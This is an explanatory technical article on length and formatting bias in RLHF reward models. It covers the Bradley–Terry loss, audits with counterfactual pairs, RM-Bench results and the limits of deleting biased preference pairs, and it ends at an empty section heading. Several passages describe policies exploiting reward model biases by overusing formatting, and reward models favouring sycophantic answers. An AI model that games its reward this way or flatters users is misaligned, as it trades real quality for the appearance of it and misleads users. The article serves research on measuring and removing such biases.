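# Removing length and format bias from reward models: filtering the preference data compared with counterfactual augmentation and regularisation

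## How a reward model learns to prefer long and formatted answers

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to predict which answers people prefer. Developers train reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage at which a language model that can already answer questions learns to answer them the way people like. They need the score because it is hard to define what makes an answer good, while most people can pick the better of two answers.

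In common preference datasets, the preferred answers tend to be longer than the rejected ones, and a reward model trained on such data tends to reward length and formatting for their own sake. A feature such as length or a list is spurious when it predicts the label without making the answer better. The obvious remedy is to remove the pairs that contain spurious features, but researchers disagree about whether that is enough. The answer depends on how the bias enters the score.

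### From pairs to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label comes from a human annotator or, often, from another model. It records which answer won, but not by how much or why. To turn such verdicts into scores, developers borrow a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The probability that the chosen answer wins is then the logistic function of the score difference:

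$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

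Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this loss and describes the usual reward model as a pretrained language model with a small linear layer on top. The layer takes the network's internal state at the last token of the answer and outputs the score. Developers commonly train on the data only once to avoid overfitting. For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is equal in size to the probability that the model gives to the rejected answer, so a pair that the model already gets right with 95% confidence has little further effect.

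*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore changes no predicted preference. The loss depends only on how the two answers differ, and the model can learn to give weight to any of those differences. If an annotator picked an answer because its facts were right, and only that answer had bullet points, the label doesn't show which feature led to the choice.

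### From scores to a policy

The language model that developers train against the reward model is the policy. In the standard set-up it writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective that Lambert gives is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

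where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the second term penalises distance between the two. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its origin, and a small one leaves it free to chase reward. There are cheaper ways to use the same scores. In best-of-n sampling the policy writes several answers and the user sees only the top-scoring one; in rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the model on such winners. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model and fits the policy to the pairs themselves, but through the same logistic loss.

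However the reward model acquires its bias, a policy trained on its scores can learn to produce the features it favours. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Lists to Emojis* that a policy can change its formatting far more easily than it can improve its content, so training for higher reward is likely to change formatting first. They expect the effect to be strongest in online training, where the policy keeps learning from its own newly scored answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF dramatically amplified a slight length bias in the preference data.

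### The imbalance in real datasets

Zhang and colleagues counted the words in preferred and unpreferred answers in four public collections. The last column is worked out from their averages.

| Dataset | Labeller | Pairs | Words, preferred | Words, unpreferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 700,000 | 167.30 | 140.01 | +19% |
| LMSYS-Arena | Human | 49,865 | 191.64 | 159.77 | +20% |
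| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 169,927 | 325.43 | 239.36 | +36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,135 | 198.34 | 175.48 | +13% |

In LMSYS-Arena, where real users voted on answers from more than 70 language models, the preferred answers were about 32 words longer. GPT-4 was the judge for both the dataset with the largest gap and the one with the smallest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because UltraFeedback averages GPT-4's separate ratings of each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, whereas the other datasets use a general judgement of which answer is better. If they are right, part of the length bias comes from what the labeller is asked.

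A difference in average length doesn't show how often the longer answer won, since a minority of very long winners could produce it. Counting wins within pairs is more informative. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports such a count for structure, meaning mainly list formatting, in 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, on which several strong open reward models were trained. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the chosen answer in 65.5% of cases. When only one used jargon, it was chosen in 54.4%.

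Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used the second version of the collection, attribute these choices to human annotators, but models made most of them in the original release. Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who built the collection, report in *Skywork-Reward* (2024) that an earlier reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 59,539 of the original 81,973 pairs. GPT-4 labelled another 8,504, which leaves 13,930 with human labels, about one in six. Some of the imbalance may therefore come from ArmoRM's own bias, passed on to later reward models through the training data.

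### One feature and one weight

A toy model shows what the loss does with such an imbalance. It is an illustration and much simpler than any real reward model. Let the score depend on structure alone, so that a structured answer scores $w$ and an unstructured one scores 0. A pair in which both answers are structured, or neither is, has a score difference of zero whatever $w$ may be and has no influence on the fit. Only one-sided pairs count. Take 1,000 of them, and let the structured answer win 655, in line with the Skywork figure. The total loss is

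$$-655 \log \sigma(w) - 345 \log \sigma(-w)$$

and it reaches its minimum where $\sigma(w) = 0.655$, that is, at

$$w = \ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

The average loss per pair falls from 0.693 at $w = 0$ to 0.644. The gain is modest, but gradient descent still moves $w$ away from 0 because the loss does not distinguish structure from valid evidence. Later sections apply each remedy to the same 1,000 pairs.

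The fitted weight gives the structured answer a 65.5% chance of winning, which matches the observed rate. But when the model ranks two answers that differ only in structure, it always puts the structured one first, and it would do the same if $w$ were 0.01. The ranking therefore doesn't reflect the 345 cases in which the plain answer won.

Optimisation magnifies the weight further. The exact solution to the objective with the distance penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Zhang and colleagues used in their DPO runs, the odds of a structured answer rise by a factor of $e^{6.4}$, or about 600. A policy that structured one answer in five at the start would end up structuring more than 99 in 100. Training usually stops short of this optimum, and scores depend on much besides formatting, but the policy still shifts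 towards structured answers.

More data of the same kind would not help either. With 10,000 one-sided pairs and 6,550 wins, the estimate is still 0.64, and only the standard error falls, from 0.07 to 0.02. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general for DPO with a log-linear policy, whose loss has the same form. It identifies two mechanisms by which a spurious feature gains weight. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, which a larger sample does not change. The first is the direct imbalance in the toy model, where the feature appears more often in the winning answer. The second, which the paper calls leakage, occurs when the feature is correlated with something that does make answers better, and so gets part of the credit. If careful writers also tend to write at length, a reward model that measures care imperfectly can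 improve its predictions by using length as well.

### When a preference for format is real

This arithmetic does not show that 0.64 is the wrong weight. If readers do like lists, a faithful reward model ought to score them higher. Lambert objects to the old dismissal of RLHF as "just style" because the form of information affects how people take it in. In one of his examples, a user asks how to sleep better. An early model replies with a single sentence about regular hours, caffeine and quiet. The richer reply sorts its advice into steps for tonight and daily habits, and it is longer partly because it contains more advice, such as what to do when sleep will not come. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) notes that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it" and does not treat the whole effect of style as error, though controlling for length and Markdown formatting changed the ranking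 of chat models on users' votes.

Moya and colleagues separate core features from spurious ones by assumption. The preference depends on core features, while spurious features may correlate with it in the training data but need not do so once the model is in use. This distinction is hard to apply to a dataset, because 655 wins out of 1,000 look the same whether readers valued the list or valued better answers that happened to contain one. Statistical controls on existing votes do not settle the matter either. Arena's *sentiment control*, a later adjustment of the same leaderboard for emotional tone, comes with the warning that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may be intrinsically correlated with better answers.

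A counterfactual pair, two answers that differ in only one feature as nearly as rewriting allows, can separate the two cases. Suppose people saw the same content with and without a list and chose the list 55 times in 100. The weight that matches their taste would be $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.20, and the remaining 0.44 would be spurious. Pushing $w$ to zero would then be overcorrection, since the model would score lists lower than people do. This is a real risk, because the size of an imbalance in the training data is a poor guide to how much of it is spurious. When Bharadwaj and colleagues showed such pairs to human judges, reward models disagreed with people least on structure, in about 15% of cases, but disagreed in more than half of cases on jargon, which had a much milder imbalance in the training data.

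The right weight also varies with the prompt. A numbered list suits a request for instructions but can spoil an argument that needs connected prose. This is presumably why the labelling prompt that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for structure includes a question about whether the query called for a list. The same is true of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues on two ways of weakening the link between reward and length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

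Zhang and colleagues warn that even a real preference can cause problems once a policy trains on it. With the "true" weight of 0.20 in the earlier calculation, the share of answers the policy structures still rises from 20% to about 65%, although the readers in the example were close to indifferent. A reward model that matches people's preferences on average can therefore still produce a policy that overuses formatting.

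### Filtering and active debiasing

Write $\ell_i$ for the Bradley–Terry loss on pair $i$. Nearly every remedy that works on the training of a reward model changes some part of the expression

$$\sum_{i} q_i\, \ell_i \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{new pairs}} \ell_j \;+\; \lambda R$$

in which $q_i$ is the weight of an existing pair and $R$ is a penalty on reliance on the feature, with strength $\lambda$. Ordinary training sets every $q_i$ to 1 and has no other terms.

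Passive filtering deletes some pairs from the training set and trains on the rest with the same loss. This sets some of the $q_i$ to 0 and adds no terms. One rule deletes every pair in which either answer has the feature, and a narrower rule deletes only pairs in which exactly one answer has it. Both rules remove evidence in favour of the feature without adding any against it. Deleting a pair also discards any information in its label about accuracy or relevance.

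Active debiasing methods make training work against the bias by adding pairs, changing labels or weights, or changing the loss. Bharadwaj and colleagues add pairs in which only the rejected answer has the unwanted feature. Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features, and pick the winner at random. Zhang and colleagues leave the pairs unchanged and penalise the correlation between the quality score and a simple count of bold words or list items. These methods partly overlap with filtering, since deleting a pair is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The practical difference is still large, because an added pair or a penalty can push $w$ down, whereas deleting a pair only stops that pair from pushing $w$ up.

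The phrase "passive data filtering" comes from Zhang and colleagues, who judged the method insufficient after deletion removed 57% of their pairs and left a weaker reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a similar comparison. "Insufficient" can mean that deletion leaves the bias in place, removes too much data, or fails once a policy trains against the reward, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, deletion could remove a reward model's preference for lists but leave too few examples for it to learn to judge well. It could also produce a model that judges well but keeps a preference for lists so slight that it shows only after a policy has spent thousands of steps exploiting it.

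## Measuring the bias before changing the data

To tell whether deletion has worked, a developer needs to know how biased the reward model was beforehand. Developers usually measure this with an audit. They choose the features to test and collect counterfactual pairs for each one. The reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the developers count how often the answer with the feature scores higher. People then judge the same pairs, which shows whether the model favours the feature more than they do. The choices made at each step can change the result, and sometimes even reverse it.

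### Choosing the features

Zhang and colleagues looked for possible biases by checking for large differences in how often each format appeared in preferred and unpreferred answers. They settled on seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". A feature is easiest to audit if a program can count it. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and finds paragraphs by counting line breaks. Jargon and vagueness are harder to count, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o label them.

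A predefined list of biases misses any that nobody thought of, and two methods from 2026 look for candidates automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for features that separate chosen from rejected answers. It found length and formatting cues in RewardBench 2, a common test set for reward models, without being told to look for them. A reward model can therefore gain or lose points on this benchmark because of style, so a good score can't replace an audit. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from a reward model's scores instead. Given 50 pairs of scored answers, it generated explanations for the scores, many of them more specific than "length" or "confidence". These explanations are hypotheses until counterfactual tests confirm them.

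### Why a correlation with length is weak evidence

Correlating the model's scores with length across ordinary answers would take less work than using pairs, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too. If they are also more complete, a reward model that values only completeness will still show a positive correlation with length. A larger sample doesn't help, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE*, because the other differences remain.

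The correlation between reward and answer length can even have the opposite sign to the bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The Skywork model's scores on that benchmark had a rank correlation of +0.27 with answer length, which suggests a mild preference for long answers. The paper's controlled test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), then padded the correct answer to about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, padded or not. Several of the newer models, including the Skywork model, picked the correct answer less often when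 it was padded.

An older reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, did favour the padded answers, as its correlation of +0.61 with length suggested. The newer model's correlation was misleading, and a developer who relied on it would have reduced the reward for length in a model that already penalised padding, at least in maths.

### Stripping a pattern and rewriting twice

Zhang and colleagues took prompts from LMSYS-Arena, had seven open chat models answer them, and kept the answers that contained a given pattern. They paired each answer with a copy that had the pattern removed, making 200 pairs for each pattern. This method is close to perfect for bold text, since deleting the asterisks leaves every word in place. List formatting is harder to remove because the items have to become sentences. An answer can't be shortened without cutting content, which is presumably why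 the audit has no win rate for length.

Stripping also tests only answers that already had the pattern. Turning a list into prose may change the score by a different amount than turning prose into a list, and Reber and colleagues found that effects in the two directions can differ substantially.

The alternative is to have a language model rewrite answers so that they gain or lose the feature. This works for almost any feature, but the rewriter also makes unrequested changes. Reber and colleagues used film reviews to demonstrate this problem. They chose a feature that should not matter, whether a review starts with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers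 the score by two points.

Their solution, called RATE, is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it started with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Neither of the two rewritten versions has typos, so the difference between them is zero, as it should be. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite of answer $y$ that has the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that lacks it. For an answer that started with the feature, the estimated effect is

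$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

and for one that started without it,

$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

The average of $\delta$ over all answers estimates how much the feature itself adds to the score. When Reber and colleagues increased the share of words with typos, this estimate stayed near zero, while the single rewrite and the plain comparison of averages both drifted away from zero. They then applied RATE to leading reward models of 2024 and found a much smaller effect of length than in the plain comparison. They therefore suggest that reported length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation.

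RATE assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Correcting typos meets the first assumption because GPT-4o does it in both directions, but lengthening an answer may not. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who built their pairs with RATE, told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else. In their example, a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise came back with a recommendation to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. A second rewrite in the other direction removes that extra advice along with the words. Their sample of a vague answer is also broken up into labelled points, so a reward model could favour it for its structure. Reber and colleagues accept that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, and recommend reading the rewrites.

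### From scores to a win rate

With the pairs in hand, the arithmetic is short. Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the answer with the feature minus the score of the other answer in pair $i$. The pattern win rate over $N$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\Delta_i > 0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta_i = 0]\Big)$$

Reward models almost never produce ties because they give decimal scores, but language models used as judges often do. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 80% of pairs, rated 19% as ties and preferred the plain version in 1%, which gives a win rate of 89.5% when each tie counts as half a win. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a similar measure, called skew, that counts only outright wins, so a judge that often gives ties will look less biased on it.

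A win rate shows how often the feature wins but not by how much. In the toy model, even a weight of 0.01 on the feature makes it win every pair. The average score gap, divided by the spread of scores, distinguishes a strong bias from a weak one, and Reber and colleagues report their effects in that form. An audit should record both numbers, because a policy can exploit even a small gap if it is consistent.

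Zhang and colleagues applied their test to seven preference models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models included conventional reward models, a judge prompted to compare answers, and a chat model trained with DPO, which implicitly defines a reward. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

| Model | Bold | List | Link | Emoji | Affirmative | Exclamation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 87.25 | 86.75 | 88.75 | 80.5 |
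| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98 | 50.5 | 27 | 55 | 28.5 | 34.5 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97 | 93.5 | 84.75 | 70.5 | 47.75 | 64.25 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 64.5 | 15 | 59.5 | 28.5 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25 | 88.75 | 75 | 97.25 | 85 | 77.75 |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 50 | 58 | 26.5 | 21 | 72 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84 | 62 | 28 | 30.5 | 38 |

Six of the seven favoured bold text, and most of those chose it almost every time. They differed widely on other patterns, and sometimes preferred the answer without the pattern. FsfairX, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, preferred the bold answer in 95.5% of pairs and the list in 68.5%, but the answer with emojis in only 15%. Zhang and colleagues describe it as free of bias on emojis and exclamation marks, although by their own standard, in which 50% means no bias, it is biased against both. OffsetBias,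 a version of FsfairX fine-tuned to remove several other biases, favoured lists even more. A low figure for one feature therefore doesn't show that a model's figures for other features will be low.

The individual numbers warrant some caution because the paper's main results and its more detailed breakdown don't always match. Zephyr's figure for lists is 50% in the main results but 82% in the breakdown, and GPT-4 Turbo's differs by about five points.

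### What to compare the win rate with

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased because the two answers differ only in the pattern. That is right only if people don't care about the pattern. Zhang and colleagues report no human judgments on their stripped pairs, so we don't know how far FsfairX's 95.5% is from what readers would choose.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the human rate as the target instead. They tested four reward models trained on the second version of the Skywork data and three language models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The features were length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed expertise.

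Averaged over the five features, the difference in a feature between the two answers correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models leaned towards these features and people leaned slightly away. These correlations are stronger evidence than correlations on ordinary answers would be, because the pairs were built to hold other properties roughly constant. The judges preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%.

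The right target varies by feature, which the averages don't show. Reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so at about the same rate. The models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. A developer who aimed for 50% on all three would remove a preference for structure that people share, stop too early on length, and see no problem with jargon, even though the reward models chose it more than twice as often as people did.

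Matching the human rate is still not enough, because a model can favour a feature as often as people do but in different pairs. The miscalibration rate catches this. With $h_i = 1$ if the human majority prefers the answer with the feature and 0 otherwise, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\Big|$$

If a model and a panel of people each favour the feature in half the pairs, independently of one another, their win rates are identical but the miscalibration rate is 50%. The results for sycophancy are close to this case. The reward models' win rate was similar to that of people, but the models disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of pairs.

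The human verdicts are too noisy to justify treating a miscalibration rate of zero as ideal, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do. After dropping ties and three-way splits, they had 89 length pairs, and their published agreement rate implies that the three judges were unanimous on only 14. Three people choosing at random between the longer answer, the shorter one and a tie would produce about the same share of unanimous verdicts. The overall preference for shorter answers, 59 pairs to 30, is too large to attribute to chance, but the verdict on any single pair is weak evidence, and a second panel would surely have disagreed with the first on many pairs.

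Majority voting also causes a problem when a preference is real but slight. If each reader in the earlier example had a 55% chance of choosing the list on every pair, majorities of three would favour the list in about 57% of pairs. A reward model with the matching weight of 0.20 would put the list first every time, so its win rate would be 100% and its miscalibration rate about 43%, even though the model was right. An audit can avoid this error by comparing the share of individual votes for the answer with the feature to the average of $\sigma(\Delta_i)$, the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Both are 55% in this example.

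### How many pairs are enough

A measured win rate has sampling error even if the pairs are built perfectly. If the true win rate is $p$, the standard error over $N$ pairs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. With 200 pairs and $p$ near 50%, that is 3.5 percentage points. For FsfairX on bold text, where the measured win rate is 95.5%, the standard error is 1.5 points, far too small to explain the difference from the 50% expected of an indifferent model.

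A win rate near 50% can be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report a bold win rate of 57.5% for a reward model trained after they had deleted every sample with bold text, and they call this a significant bias. But 57.5% is 115 wins in 200, just over two standard errors above 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 64%, so it is barely distinguishable from no preference. Their table has 42 win rates, for seven models and six patterns, and about two of them would fall this far from 50% by chance even if no model had any bias.

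Human comparisons are even less precise. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 points, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' measurements of the change between two versions of a reward model have 95% intervals of roughly 10 to 15 points either way. Anyone comparing models before and after a remedy should score the same pairs with both and look at the pairs whose ranking changed.

Testing more pairs is affordable. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs, so 800 would bring it down to 1.8 points. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Human judgements cost much more. They were $1 each in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, and at that rate three judgements on each of 800 pairs would cost about $2,400. But a larger test set does not reduce the variation between training runs. Two reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds may differ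 in their biases, and measuring that difference requires repeated training.

### When style competes with correctness

Counterfactual pairs show whether a reward model rewards a feature when the answers are otherwise equivalent, but not whether that feature can outweigh a mistake. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this with more than 1,300 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect version gives nine comparisons. Hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, easy accuracy the three in which the correct answer has it, and normal accuracy the three in which the styles match.

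The best model overall in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, where guessing would score 50%, and 28.4% on the maths ones. These low scores don't come from style alone, since a model that can't spot the error will also do badly, so the gap between easy and hard accuracy is a better guide to bias.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives scores for newer models, which show how outdated the 2024 result has become. The first three rows below come from the original benchmark paper.

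| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

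SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy among the leading models of 2024, but it did worse on the easy comparisons than on the hard ones. It seems to have given elaborate answers lower scores, which raises accuracy on the hard comparisons. The newest Skywork models improved on all three measures. In the best of them, the gap between easy and hard accuracy fell from 42 points to 4, so most of the bias that this benchmark can detect is gone from that model.

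The newer models are not necessarily neutral. On RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B still does about ten points better when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, yet the same model penalised padding in the maths test by Fein and colleagues. A typical chat answer in RM-Bench grows from 40 tokens in the concise style to 351 in the detailed style and gains information, whereas the padded maths answers mostly gain words. The model may well have learned to tell useful length from padding, but it penalises padding so strongly that it scores some wrong answers above correct ones.

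A test that only checks for bias towards long, heavily formatted answers cannot detect overcorrection. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a set of 1,000 pairs from Arena in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other, has at least as much Markdown, and lost the human vote. A reward model that always picked the shorter, plainer answer would score 100% on this set. Adding pairs in which people preferred the longer answer would help developers detect this.

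These improvements also depend on the training data. *Patterning in Practice* trained a new reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the unmodified second version of the Skywork collection, and it scored 87.6% on the easy comparisons and 42.4% on the hard ones. A developer who trains on that dataset today should expect a bias similar to that of reward models from 2024.

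## Deleting the pairs that carry the bias

A developer whose audit has found an unwanted preference for lists can begin by deleting pairs that contain lists, since a short program can find most of them. When Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of passive filtering, it removed most of the bias that they could measure, but the reward model also became less accurate, and the experiment doesn't show why. Their conclusion that filtering "is not sufficient" is therefore broader than their figures support.

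### What deletion does to the weight

In the toy model, a structured answer scores $w$, a plain one scores 0, and the structured answer wins 655 of 1,000 one-sided pairs. Let $f$ be 1 for a structured answer and 0 for a plain one, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer. The gradient of the loss on one pair is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = -(1-p)\,(f_c - f_r)$$

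where $f_c$ belongs to the chosen answer and $f_r$ to the rejected one. A win for the structured answer pushes $w$ up, a win for the plain answer pushes it down, and the pushes balance at 0.64. Once the developer has deleted all 1,000 pairs, $f_c$ equals $f_r$ in every pair that remains, and the gradient is zero. Nothing pushes $w$ up any more, but nothing pushes it down either, so it stays at its starting value.

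That value isn't necessarily zero. Developers often build a reward model by replacing a chat model's final layer with a randomly initialised one, as Liu and colleagues did for the first Skywork models. The random layer gives each property of an answer a small positive or negative weight, so two training runs on the same filtered data could end with slight preferences in opposite directions.

A reward model can also learn to favour structure through correlated features. The final layer of a real network takes thousands of internal signals as input, and one signal may respond to several properties of an answer. Suppose that a signal has a value of 1 for a long answer and 0.25 for a list. The developer deletes every pair that contains a list, but the longer answer is preferred in 60% of the remaining pairs. Training gives the signal a weight of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, so a list adds about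 0.10 to an answer's score even though no training pair contained one.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, which proposes a debiasing method called DIR, reports a possible real case of this. In the second version of the Skywork collection, the chosen answers are shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). Yet when a plain reward model was trained on this collection, its scores on RM-Bench correlated with length at +0.53. The paper infers that the Bradley–Terry loss itself tends to pick up a "longer is better" rule. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because a few very long rejected answers could explain the difference in averages, and the longer answers in RM-Bench also contain more information. Still, the result is what one would expect if the preference came from the base model or some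 correlated feature.

Deletion discards the evidence for any real preference as well as for the spurious part. If readers' taste for lists justifies a weight of 0.20, as in the earlier example, but $w$ ends near zero, deletion has overcorrected, and the developer has no setting to adjust.

### Why an incomplete filter may achieve little

Suppose that the filter misses 100 of the 1,000 one-sided pairs at random. The structured answer wins 65 or 66 of those, so the best-fitting weight is still about 0.64, though its standard error rises from 0.07 to 0.21. The clean pairs can't dilute the bias, however many there are, because their gradient on $w$ is zero. In practice developers stop training after a pass or two, so 100 pairs may not move the weight all the way to 0.64, but they still move it in that direction.

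Length bias is harder still to delete, because every answer has a length and the developer can only remove the pairs whose lengths differ a lot. Suppose the log-odds of the longer answer winning equal the logarithm of the length ratio. An answer twice as long as its rival then wins 67% of the time, and an answer 10% longer wins 52.4% of the time. If the developer keeps only pairs with a 10% difference, the data look almost balanced. But a logistic fit to 30,000 such pairs would still recover the original weight of 1, with a standard error of 0.12, and would predict that an answer of double length wins 67% of the time.

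In both cases, a filter that selects pairs by the feature, without looking at the label, doesn't change how the label depends on the feature in the remaining pairs. A neural network may not extrapolate as neatly as a one-weight model, so the length example shows only what could happen. Even so, it means that success in removing list bias by deletion is only weak evidence that deletion would remove length bias. Zhang and colleagues tested deletion only on bold text and lists, which, unlike length, an answer can lack altogether.

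### The experiment on UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback has several rated answers to each prompt. Zhang and colleagues paired answers whose scores differed by more than 1.0, which gave them 71,600 pairs. They trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these pairs, with a single pass over the data. They then deleted every pair in which either answer contained bold text or a list, which removed 57% of the pairs, and trained a second model in the same way on the remaining pairs, about 30,800.

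They audited both models with the 200 stripped pairs for each pattern. They measured accuracy on RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2), where each item has a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. They first removed the items in which only one answer had bold text or a list, so that a preference for these formats could not affect either model's score. All figures in the table are percentages.

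| Training data | Bold win rate | List win rate | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 71,600 pairs | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Pairs with bold or lists deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Change | −40.0 | −40.0 | −6.1 | −7.0 | −7.6 | −3.7 |

After deletion, both win rates are within one standard error of 50%, the rate Zhang and colleagues expect from an unbiased model, so deletion worked by their standard.

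Their statement that deletion "does not completely eliminate pattern bias" is based on another model, the baseline for a different experiment in the same paper. That model was also trained on the UltraFeedback pairs left after deletion, and its win rates were 57.5% for bold text and 51.0% for lists. The figure for lists shows no bias, and the one for bold text is barely distinguishable from no preference, as the section on measurement explained.

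The two filtered models appear to share a base model, a dataset and a deletion rule, yet their bold win rates differ by 8.5 points, or 17 pairs in 200. If the procedures were identical, differences between training runs may account for much of this gap, since such variation is expected when no training pair affects the weight for bold text. In that case, a single run can't determine whether a small bias remains. Several runs with different random seeds would show whether the win rates centre on 50% or slightly above it.

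The 50% target is less clearly right for lists. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit, people chose the structured answer about as often as reward models did, in roughly nine pairs out of ten. Their pairs came from a different source and were rewritten by a different method, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to UltraFeedback. But if it holds even roughly, the drop from 92.5% to 52.5% removed a preference that readers share. That would mean the filter was too effective on lists, the opposite of the paper's complaint.

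### What the deletion cost

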